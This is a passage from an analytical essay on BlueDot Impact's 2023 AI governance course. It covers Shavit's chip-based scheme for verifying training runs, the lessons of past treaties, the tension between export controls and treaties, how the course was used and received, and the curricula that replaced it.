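A treaty might avoid that kind of confrontation, but only if each side can tell whether the other is cheating. The same chips can train a useful model or a cyberweapon, depending only on the code and data, so counting chips is not enough. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), the main reading of week 6, proposes a way to tell such training runs apart. (Chinchilla was a large language model from 2022.) The design assumes that a chip owner will break the rules only if it can still appear to comply, and that it may have help from government hackers.

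Record-keeping begins with the chip's built-in software, which at random moments copies whatever part of a model's weights is in the chip's memory. If the timing were predictable, the owner could swap in fake weights just before each copy. The owner stores the copy, and the software records only a hash, a short code calculated from it. An inspector cannot work out the weights from the hash, but can use it later to check that the owner has handed over the right file.

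Inspectors cannot tell from the weights how the owner produced them, so the owner also keeps a transcript of each training run, containing the data, the settings and a series of intermediate versions of the model. They choose a few stretches of the run, repeat each from one saved version, and check that the result approximately matches the next, since hardware noise makes an exact match unlikely. The inspectors do this on an isolated group of computers that both sides trust, without seeing the raw data or weights. If the transcript is genuine, they can use it to check whether the run broke a rule, such as a limit on computing power, a ban on training with code for cyberattacks, or a maximum score on a test of dangerous abilities.

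An owner could still cheat with chips that nobody knew about. An international body would therefore keep a directory tracking every advanced chip from the factory to its final owner. Shavit thought this feasible because in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training. Inspectors would then choose chips at random from the directory, confirm that the owner still had them, read the hashes and look for tampering.

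They need only catch one chip from each illegal run. If q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run, then the number of chips they must inspect to have a probability p of catching it is

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q).

Take a run of about 10^25 operations that lasts 30 days, in a world with ten million chips as fast as Nvidia's H100. The run needs about 3,820 of them. If each chip records its memory once every ten days on average, the chance that it does so at least once in the 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. So q is 0.000382 × 0.95, or about 0.00036. For a 90% chance of catching the run, inspectors must check about 6,300 chips a month, or 77,000 a year. Shavit's results for other runs, again with ten million chips, show how strongly the work depends on size:

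| Training run | Operations | Inspections a year | Share of all chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2,430,000 | 24% |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10^24 | 299,000 | 3% |
| Projected model, 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10^24 | 77,200 | 0.8% |
| Projected model, 1 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10^26 | 6,020 | 0.06% |

The inspection burden depends on how large a run is compared with the world's total computing power. Faster chips make a run of a given size harder to find, because the run needs fewer chips. Shavit allowed for this by assuming chips three times as fast as the H100, which raises the 77,000 inspections to about 232,000. At 1,000 inspections per person a year, that would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 in 2021.

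The comparison is encouraging, but it counts only visits to chips, not the work of checking transcripts, which no one had yet found a reliable way to do. Researchers had already fooled earlier versions of the method, and a government that knows the true transcript and can afford extra computing power would be better placed to forge one. Shavit wrote that there "may be a long way to go". The core readings also included Ben Garfinkel's tour of emerging cryptographic technologies, but Shavit judged the existing cryptographic methods for proving facts about training too inefficient for the largest models.

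Even a perfect transcript test would leave other gaps. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Scientists use the same chips for work such as climate modelling, which the software cannot easily distinguish from AI training, so inspectors would have to exempt some chips. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that an owner agreed to have monitored. The scheme would also miss small training runs, and could not stop people from copying a finished model and running it on ordinary hardware.

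### What earlier treaties suggest

States have accepted intrusive inspections before. Shavit's example is the START treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors randomly check its missiles in return for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* collects excerpts about other cases, mostly nuclear.

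The most ambitious proposal for international nuclear control was the Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946, under which a United Nations authority would have owned the world's uranium mines and all production of material for bombs. It won wide support soon after Hiroshima, when people could see the danger and distrusted ordinary politics. But that support was fragile and could be undermined by secrecy, muddled policymaking and security fears. AI may be harder to control than nuclear weapons because private companies develop it, its economic value is much greater, and its risks are harder to see. There is also no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful, whereas a country that can reliably retaliate gains little from more nuclear weapons.

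The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved more. In 1960 John F. Kennedy feared that 10, 15 or 20 countries could have nuclear weapons by the end of 1964. In 2023 nine countries had them, and only three of those had acquired them after the treaty took effect in 1970. Alliances, sanctions and an Israeli air strike on a Syrian reactor also helped limit the spread.

Paul Scharre's excerpt on why some weapons bans last is less encouraging for a treaty based on computing power. Countries keep to a ban when they expect retaliation, can see whether others are complying, and do not think they are giving up a weapon that could win a war. Simple rules work best. European armies did not use poison gas against each other in the Second World War, but attempts to spare civilians from bombing failed. A rule against training runs that use more than 10^25 operations is clear, but the number is arbitrary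 and would need to change as algorithms improved. Scharre found that successful bans on new weapons tend to focus on the weapons' intended purpose instead of technical limits, and the purpose of a general-purpose model is hard to specify.

Cass Sunstein's comparison of two environmental treaties suggests that persuasion may matter as much as inspection. The United States backed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer because the cuts would have been worth making even if no other country made them. It opposed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change because its own analysis found that the costs to the country would exceed the benefits. Similarly, a government convinced that a reckless training run could kill its own citizens would have a reason for restraint whatever its rivals did, while one that doubted the danger would see mostly the drawbacks. The arguments of weeks 2 and 3 therefore bear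 on whether a treaty is possible as well as whether it is desirable.

Vermeer (2024) concludes in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that a system modelled on nuclear governance may suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to acquire and dependent on physical assets that others can monitor. Falling training costs would gradually remove the last two conditions, so a treaty would have limited time to work, as would an export ban.

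### Whether chip controls get in the way of treaties

Week 5's policies would deny chips to the same countries that week 6's agreements need as signatories. A government that has lost access to a technology may well suspect that inspections are another way to hold it back. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes China's reaction when members of the US Congress moved to put three more export measures into the annual defence bill in July 2026. The reaction shows public anger but doesn't show what China would accept in a negotiation.

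The damage to the supply chain could last longer. *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how Chinese companies have worked hard to make their chip supply independent of countries allied with the United States. If they succeed, the coalition will no longer be able to withhold chips, and it will no longer be practical for inspectors to count them, because production will no longer be limited to a small number of factories.

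Supporters of export controls can answer that the Non-Proliferation Treaty itself depends on them, since it allows suppliers to export nuclear material only to countries that accept IAEA safeguards. Heim proposes a similar condition for chips: "you only get these chips if you follow these rules". A coalition that sold chips to everyone would have less to offer in return for inspections. Enforcing export controls also requires finding out where chips go, which is much of the work of building Shavit's directory. The Chip Security Act, one of several bills before Congress in late 2026, would require companies to track advanced AI chips to prevent smuggling, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

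But the nuclear comparison works only if a country can regain access by complying, and the 2022 controls did not offer China that option. Shavit suggested that verification could create it, by letting the two governments agree on permitted uses and resume sales. Advocates of treaties can also point out that denial becomes less effective over time. The nuclear history that BlueDot excerpted calls secrecy and denial "waning assets", because other countries industrialise and information spreads. On this view, the coalition should bargain while its controls still give it leverage.

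So export controls and treaties can support each other, but a coalition probably cannot have both a treaty and a permanent lead. A coalition that intends to stay ahead indefinitely has no reason to give its rival equal access to chips, and without that access the rival has little reason to accept inspections. BlueDot left participants to weigh the two approaches. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) still thought it too soon to say whether non-proliferation, verified agreements or an international monopoly on advanced AI was most feasible. A monopoly would need less invasive monitoring but might erode national sovereignty.

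*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to add three chip bills to the defence bill. One would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, though the government still allowed sales of the older H200 case by case. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and that Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

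### Other proposals and career advice

Week 7 covered ideas that did not fit the main argument. In two short documents, its 2018 charter and its 2019 announcement of a company that capped investors' profits, OpenAI tried to limit its own conduct. The charter promised that OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and would help it instead. Such promises need no new law, but a company can drop them when competition gets harder. Karnofsky wrote about what other AI companies could do.

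Luke Muehlhauser's *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* is closer to the material from the earlier weeks. Its ideas include tracking chips, licensing large training runs, reporting accidents and being able to shut down large computing clusters quickly. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace argued that people worried about AI had been too quick to dismiss slowing it down, and that an arms race was not inevitable. If she is right, the coalition may not need to race.

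The paper by Ho and colleagues was an optional reading. It proposes four international institutions, each modelled on existing ones:

| Institution and task | Example of a model | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI: establish what experts agree on | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Little research so far; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization: set standards and perhaps monitor compliance | IAEA | Persuading states to join; keeping up with AI |
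| Frontier AI Collaborative: give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Spreading dangerous abilities along with useful ones |
| AI Safety Project: bring researchers together to work on safety | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting access to models; taking researchers away from leading companies |

Ho and colleagues expected adequate monitoring to be very difficult between major rivals, which is where the ideas in week 6 most depend on it. They thought monitoring might be feasible where geopolitical competition was on a smaller scale.

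Week 8 covered careers. The July list had guides to AI policy work in the United States and Europe, China-related work and strategy research, along with Sam Clarke's article on the skills the field lacked. *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* was for people with engineering or scientific training. They could work on problems that Shavit's paper left unsolved, such as how to design the chip software, inspect data centres and find a test that a forged transcript could not pass.

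## How the curriculum was used, judged and replaced

### Participants' projects

After the careers week, participants spent the last four weeks of the course on a project of their own. Darryl Wright, who took the course in October 2023, wrote about an idea that week 7 covered briefly, a "CERN for AI", which would be an international laboratory modelled on the European physics centre. Wright found some versions of the proposal vague, and unclear about whether they were meant to make AI safer or more capable. Wright also thought the comparison might make people wrongly believe they knew how to set up such an organisation, and so tried to identify what makes CERN successful and how that could apply to AI. The analogy is hard to apply because CERN does basic research, while frontier AI is a commercial product with military uses.

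BlueDot Impact published the paper as one of the round's top submissions, so it is a poor guide to what most participants produced.

Mitchell Reynolds, whose public notes preserve the July 2023 list, also kept the readings for a project track on field-building, which means bringing people, money and organisations into an area of work. According to *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, the track began with 45 minutes of reading, which included two pieces from outside AI, Kevin O'Neil's essay on what public health can teach field-builders and a 2009 guide for charitable funders. The next week's hour of reading included Stanford University's measurements of AI progress and a review of the arguments that AI could cause explosive economic growth.

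BlueDot had only recently given the project weeks much structure. In a review of 2023, it called the projects in its February alignment course "totally unstructured and not helpful", and wrote that by October its pandemics course was producing high-quality work. BlueDot did not rate the projects from the July governance round, which fell between the two. *AI Governance Course*, the page advertising the April 2024 round, claimed that earlier top projects had put people in touch with government policy teams or directly influenced policy, but gave no examples.

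### How many people used the list

BlueDot Impact reported that its governance course had more than 600 graduates by about the end of 2023. This is the only published total for governance alone. It includes graduates from 2022, who used the older list, and BlueDot gave no separate numbers for the two rounds in 2023, so the share who used the 2023 curriculum is unknown.

BlueDot's larger totals combine several courses. In its review of 2023, BlueDot reported more than 2,000 graduates across its AI safety courses. It later said it had trained 3,500 people in 110 countries, a total that includes biosecurity students. The AI Safety Fundamentals website had over 10,000 visitors a month in late 2023, but they could have come for the alignment course instead.

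BlueDot estimated that more than 100 local groups around the world were using its curricula to run their own courses without any active encouragement, but here too it didn't say how many taught governance. Groups could use the reading lists and BlueDot's session plans as long as they followed its guidance. The University of Wisconsin–Madison reported in November 2023 that one group there taught both alignment and governance locally, and directed people to online curricula when its classes were closed.

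The best-documented reuse of the 2023 list is a course that Michelle Nie taught at Sciences Po, a French university, in the June 2024 semester. Nie published the slides and activities in *AI Governance* as a companion to the 2023 curriculum, so that other teachers and reading groups could copy and adapt them. BlueDot itself had already started using a new list that spring.

An entry in the online learning library of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) is weaker evidence. The entry, for BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance for Policy Makers* (2025), was added in August 2025 and repeats the 2023 course description word for word. But BlueDot had kept that description on its website after changing the readings, so NHS staff who followed the entry may have found a different course. The entry had no ratings.

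*Canadian AI Policy Course* treats BlueDot's governance course as sufficient background for applicants, without specifying which version. This suggests the course had become a recognised introduction to the field, but does not provide evidence about the 2023 readings.

### What people thought of it

Most of the published praise comes from BlueDot's own advertising. On the page for the April 2024 round, Michael Aird, an adviser at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called the curriculum "probably the best public reading list on AI Governance" and said he recommended it to new staff on his research team. His endorsement is the most useful because he was judging the readings and had a professional reason to care about their quality.

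The other testimonials are about careers or teaching. Matthew Bradbury described the course as a first step from economics to a job on AI risk in the British government. Mishka Nemes of the Alan Turing Institute, who had designed educational programmes, praised the teaching in a testimonial on BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Operations Bootcamp*. Alexandra Souly credited the course with a career change that involved raising money, leaving a job, returning to university and later joining the UK AI Safety Institute. Souly could hardly have done all that between the end of the July 2023 round and early 2024, so this testimonial is almost certainly about an earlier version of the course.

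BlueDot chose all of these, and none of the four graduates or experts said which version they had seen. Independent reviews would be more informative, but they are scarce. Clifford (2023), in *Thread*, invited people to share their reflections on the alignment course, but there seems to be no similar discussion of the governance course. By October 2024, BlueDot's blog had several posts evaluating the alignment course, while its one post specifically about governance was on advertising.

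*Governance Course* reviews a version of the curriculum that Harvard's AI safety club had modified, with readings from as late as 2024. The reviewer called the sources "a bit outdated" because OpenAI's o3 and other new models had come out since, but that criticism doesn't apply to the 2023 list. The review also covers Buchanan's essay on the AI triad, which the July cohort had read too. The reviewer found it mostly concerned with making AI more capable, though useful on policy. The review stopped after the first week because writing it was getting in the way of learning the material.

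One reply to the review is relevant to weeks 5 and 6. The commenter argued that once AI systems greatly speed up research on algorithms, dangerous models may need so little computing power that chip controls can no longer stop people from building them. The controls could still limit how many copies people run. The 2023 readings had described falling training costs as a gradual trend that left governments some years to act.

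Two people who designed a more advanced course made a broader complaint. Kambar, Rafael A and ENAIS (2025) wrote in *Introducing Deep Dive, a 201 AI policy course* that introductory programmes cover the basics well but leave many graduates "lost at a crossroads", without the strategic understanding they need to deal with international rules and geopolitics. (ENAIS is a European network for AI safety.) They were promoting their own course and did not name BlueDot.

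The complaint only partly fits the 2023 curriculum, which spent two of its eight weeks on geopolitics and had participants choose between rival strategies. It explained much less about how existing laws worked in different countries, which Deep Dive covers in a full session. Deep Dive also has an optional session on arguments against regulating AI, while the 2023 week on regulation had no core reading by a critic of regulation.

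BlueDot co-founder Jamie Bernardi has described two objections to AI Safety Fundamentals in its early years, before the 2023 governance list existed. One was that serious people could learn from the original papers and posts without a course, as most researchers in the field had done. Bernardi accepted that such people were likely to be good researchers, but replied that assembling their own curriculum wastes their time and that they might miss the most important work. A field also eventually needs more people than the few who will persist without help, and a public curriculum lets outsiders see what is missing or wrong. These are good reasons to publish a reading list but weaker reasons to spend money teaching it, because the case for teaching depends more on whether people learn better in a group.

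The other objection was that a course about AGI could draw people into building it. Bernardi thought this worry was reasonable before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. He answered that most applicants wanted to work on safety, and that after ChatGPT everyone was hearing about AGI anyway, so the course added little. He admitted that this did not satisfy everyone. Applicants' stated intentions are weak evidence of what they will do several years later, but the point about ChatGPT is a good defence of the 2023 governance course, which was aimed largely at people in policy and did not teach enough to build a model.

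Nobody appears to have published a detailed criticism of the 2023 list itself. This is only weak evidence that the list was good, since people who dislike a free course can stop doing the reading.

### Whether the course changed what graduates did

Bernardi reported that close to 80% of participants completed AI Safety Fundamentals, and that the average completion rate across BlueDot's courses was about 75%, compared with around 20% for large open online courses. Neither BlueDot figure is specific to governance. BlueDot's records from the period are also incomplete. At the start of 2023 it wasn't tracking attendance and did not know whether participants did the reading, but by the end of the year it had built a system to record both.

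BlueDot's later, better data gave different completion rates depending on what counted as completion. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reported that 67% of participants attended the eighth session, but only 50% completed a project. BlueDot rated 56% of the submitted projects as high-quality, so if each person who completed a project submitted one, about 28% of participants produced high-quality projects.

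Finishing a course is also different from doing something because of it. The closest thing to a study of results is BlueDot's analysis of its 2022 alignment course, to which it had admitted 342 people. BlueDot Impact looked up their careers online and surveyed them in January 2024:

| Participants in the 2022 alignment course | Number |
|---|---|
| Offered a place | 342 |
| Working on AI safety at the start | 18 |
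| Working on it roughly full-time in 2024 | 123 |
| Increase | 105 |
| Of the increase, already wanted to work on AI safety | 85 |
| Of the increase, had expressed no such interest | 20 |

BlueDot believed that most of the 20 would not have entered the field without the course, though in its conclusion it credited the course with all 20. It thought the course had helped the other 85 find good jobs sooner. At about £440 a student, the course cost roughly £150,000, or £7,500 for each of the 20. That would be cheap if BlueDot is right about them, but it based its judgement on their earlier career plans and their survey answers. It has published no equivalent for the governance course, which cost about £600 a participant in 2024.

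*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined 17 programmes that train people for AI safety work, including BlueDot, and found that none had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who did not take part. BlueDot advertised that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" without defining an impactful role, explaining its method or saying how many graduates it had counted. Even if a programme does help its graduates get hired, this might not benefit the field much, because they may only displace equally good candidates.

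Bernardi had conceded the main point in 2024, writing that people take courses on subjects that already interest them, so "you'll never know the counterfactual". Thomas-Walters was more optimistic. Most programmes reject many applicants, and those who narrowly missed a place probably differ little from those who narrowly got one, so a programme could compare how many in each group were working on AI safety 18 months later.

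This comparison would be flawed for the July 2023 round because BlueDot pointed rejected applicants to the public reading list. If they read it, the comparison would measure the effect of the discussions, projects and contacts, but not of the readings.

Better evidence may exist unpublished. Ryan Kidd of MATS, another of the programmes, replied to Thomas-Walters that the funder Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail without publishing the results. He said it had probably done the same for its other large grantees.

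### What replaced the 2023 list

BlueDot began using a substantially different reading list in spring 2024. The changes appear in recordings that BlueDot Impact (2024) released that April and May. Participants now read about the possible benefits of AI in a McKinsey report on economic growth and an essay by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The 2023 list had no core reading devoted to benefits. The new list also covered existing policy in much more depth, including the European Union's AI Act, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, and the declaration that governments signed at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November. A long report explained how China makes its AI regulations, which the 2023 list had covered only in broader overviews.

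Governments had been active since July 2023, so a course that mainly discussed what they might do would soon have looked dated. The rewrite also added resilience, or preparing society to withstand harm from AI. BlueDot Impact introduced it in *AI Safety Fundamentals* as an "under-discussed lever", using biosecurity as the example. A later *AI Safety Fundamentals* recording covers a paper on resilience that Bernardi co-wrote. Resilience becomes more important if cheaper training means that dangerous models will eventually spread whatever the cautious coalition does.

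BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance (2024)* and *AI Governance (2024-2025)* have the same eight unit titles. By 2026, BlueDot had a six-unit course called Frontier AI Governance. The table lists each course's units in their original order, so units in the same row may cover different subjects.

| Unit | 2023 | 2024–2025 | Frontier AI Governance (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction to machine learning | How AI systems work | State of play at the frontier |
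| 2 | Potential catastrophic risks | The promise and perils of AI | Power, windows, and dependencies |
| 3 | Challenges in achieving AI safety | Foundations of AI governance | The proposal landscape |
| 4 | Standards and regulations | The AI policy toolkit | Race conditions, power concentration and governance in the limit |
| 5 | Non-proliferation | How AI is governed today | Contested questions in AI governance |
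| 6 | International agreements | Governance at frontier AI companies | Finding your leverage point |
| 7 | Additional proposals | Proposals to govern AI | |
| 8 | Career advice | Contributing to AI governance | |

The 2024 course went back to surveying the field, as the course had done before 2023, instead of following a single argument as the 2023 list had. It dropped the separate weeks on non-proliferation and international agreements. Company governance, a small part of week 7 in 2023, got its own unit.

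Some of the curriculum's readings stayed in use after its argument was dropped. BlueDot Impact's *How AI Systems Work* again has Buchanan's essay and one of Richard Ngo's introductions as core readings, after the archived 2023 list had made them optional. The videos on neural networks went from core to optional.

The course description changed more slowly than the course. BlueDot Impact's *Governance Course* (2025) gives April 2025 as the date of the last update, but still uses the 2023 wording to list standards, regulation and "foreign policy approaches" as topics. BlueDot later moved its courses to bluedot.org, partly because of the growing overlap between people interested in AI and people interested in biosecurity. Past participants kept access to their materials.

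BlueDot then shortened the governance course. *AI Governance*, from late 2025, took less than 30 hours, and in July 2026 BlueDot described a 25-hour course that people should preferably take after one on AGI strategy. By November the course was longer again: *Frontier AI Governance* takes about 40 hours, over six days or six weeks, and requires no earlier course. That is about as much time as BlueDot asked for in the eight reading weeks of 2023, but without the four weeks of project work that followed them.

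The May 2026 outline in BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* leaves out the introduction to machine learning and starts with how to judge companies' claims about their models. Evaluations were a proposal in week 4 of the 2023 list; participants now study the organisations that carry them out and the reports companies publish about new models. They spend more than two hours on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Slowing down AI, the subject of a single essay in 2023, is now one of five "contested questions", along with whether companies should release the weights of increasingly capable models. The other three concern international governance, government control of AGI and the geopolitics of dangerous capabilities. BlueDot still marked all three as work in progress in May.
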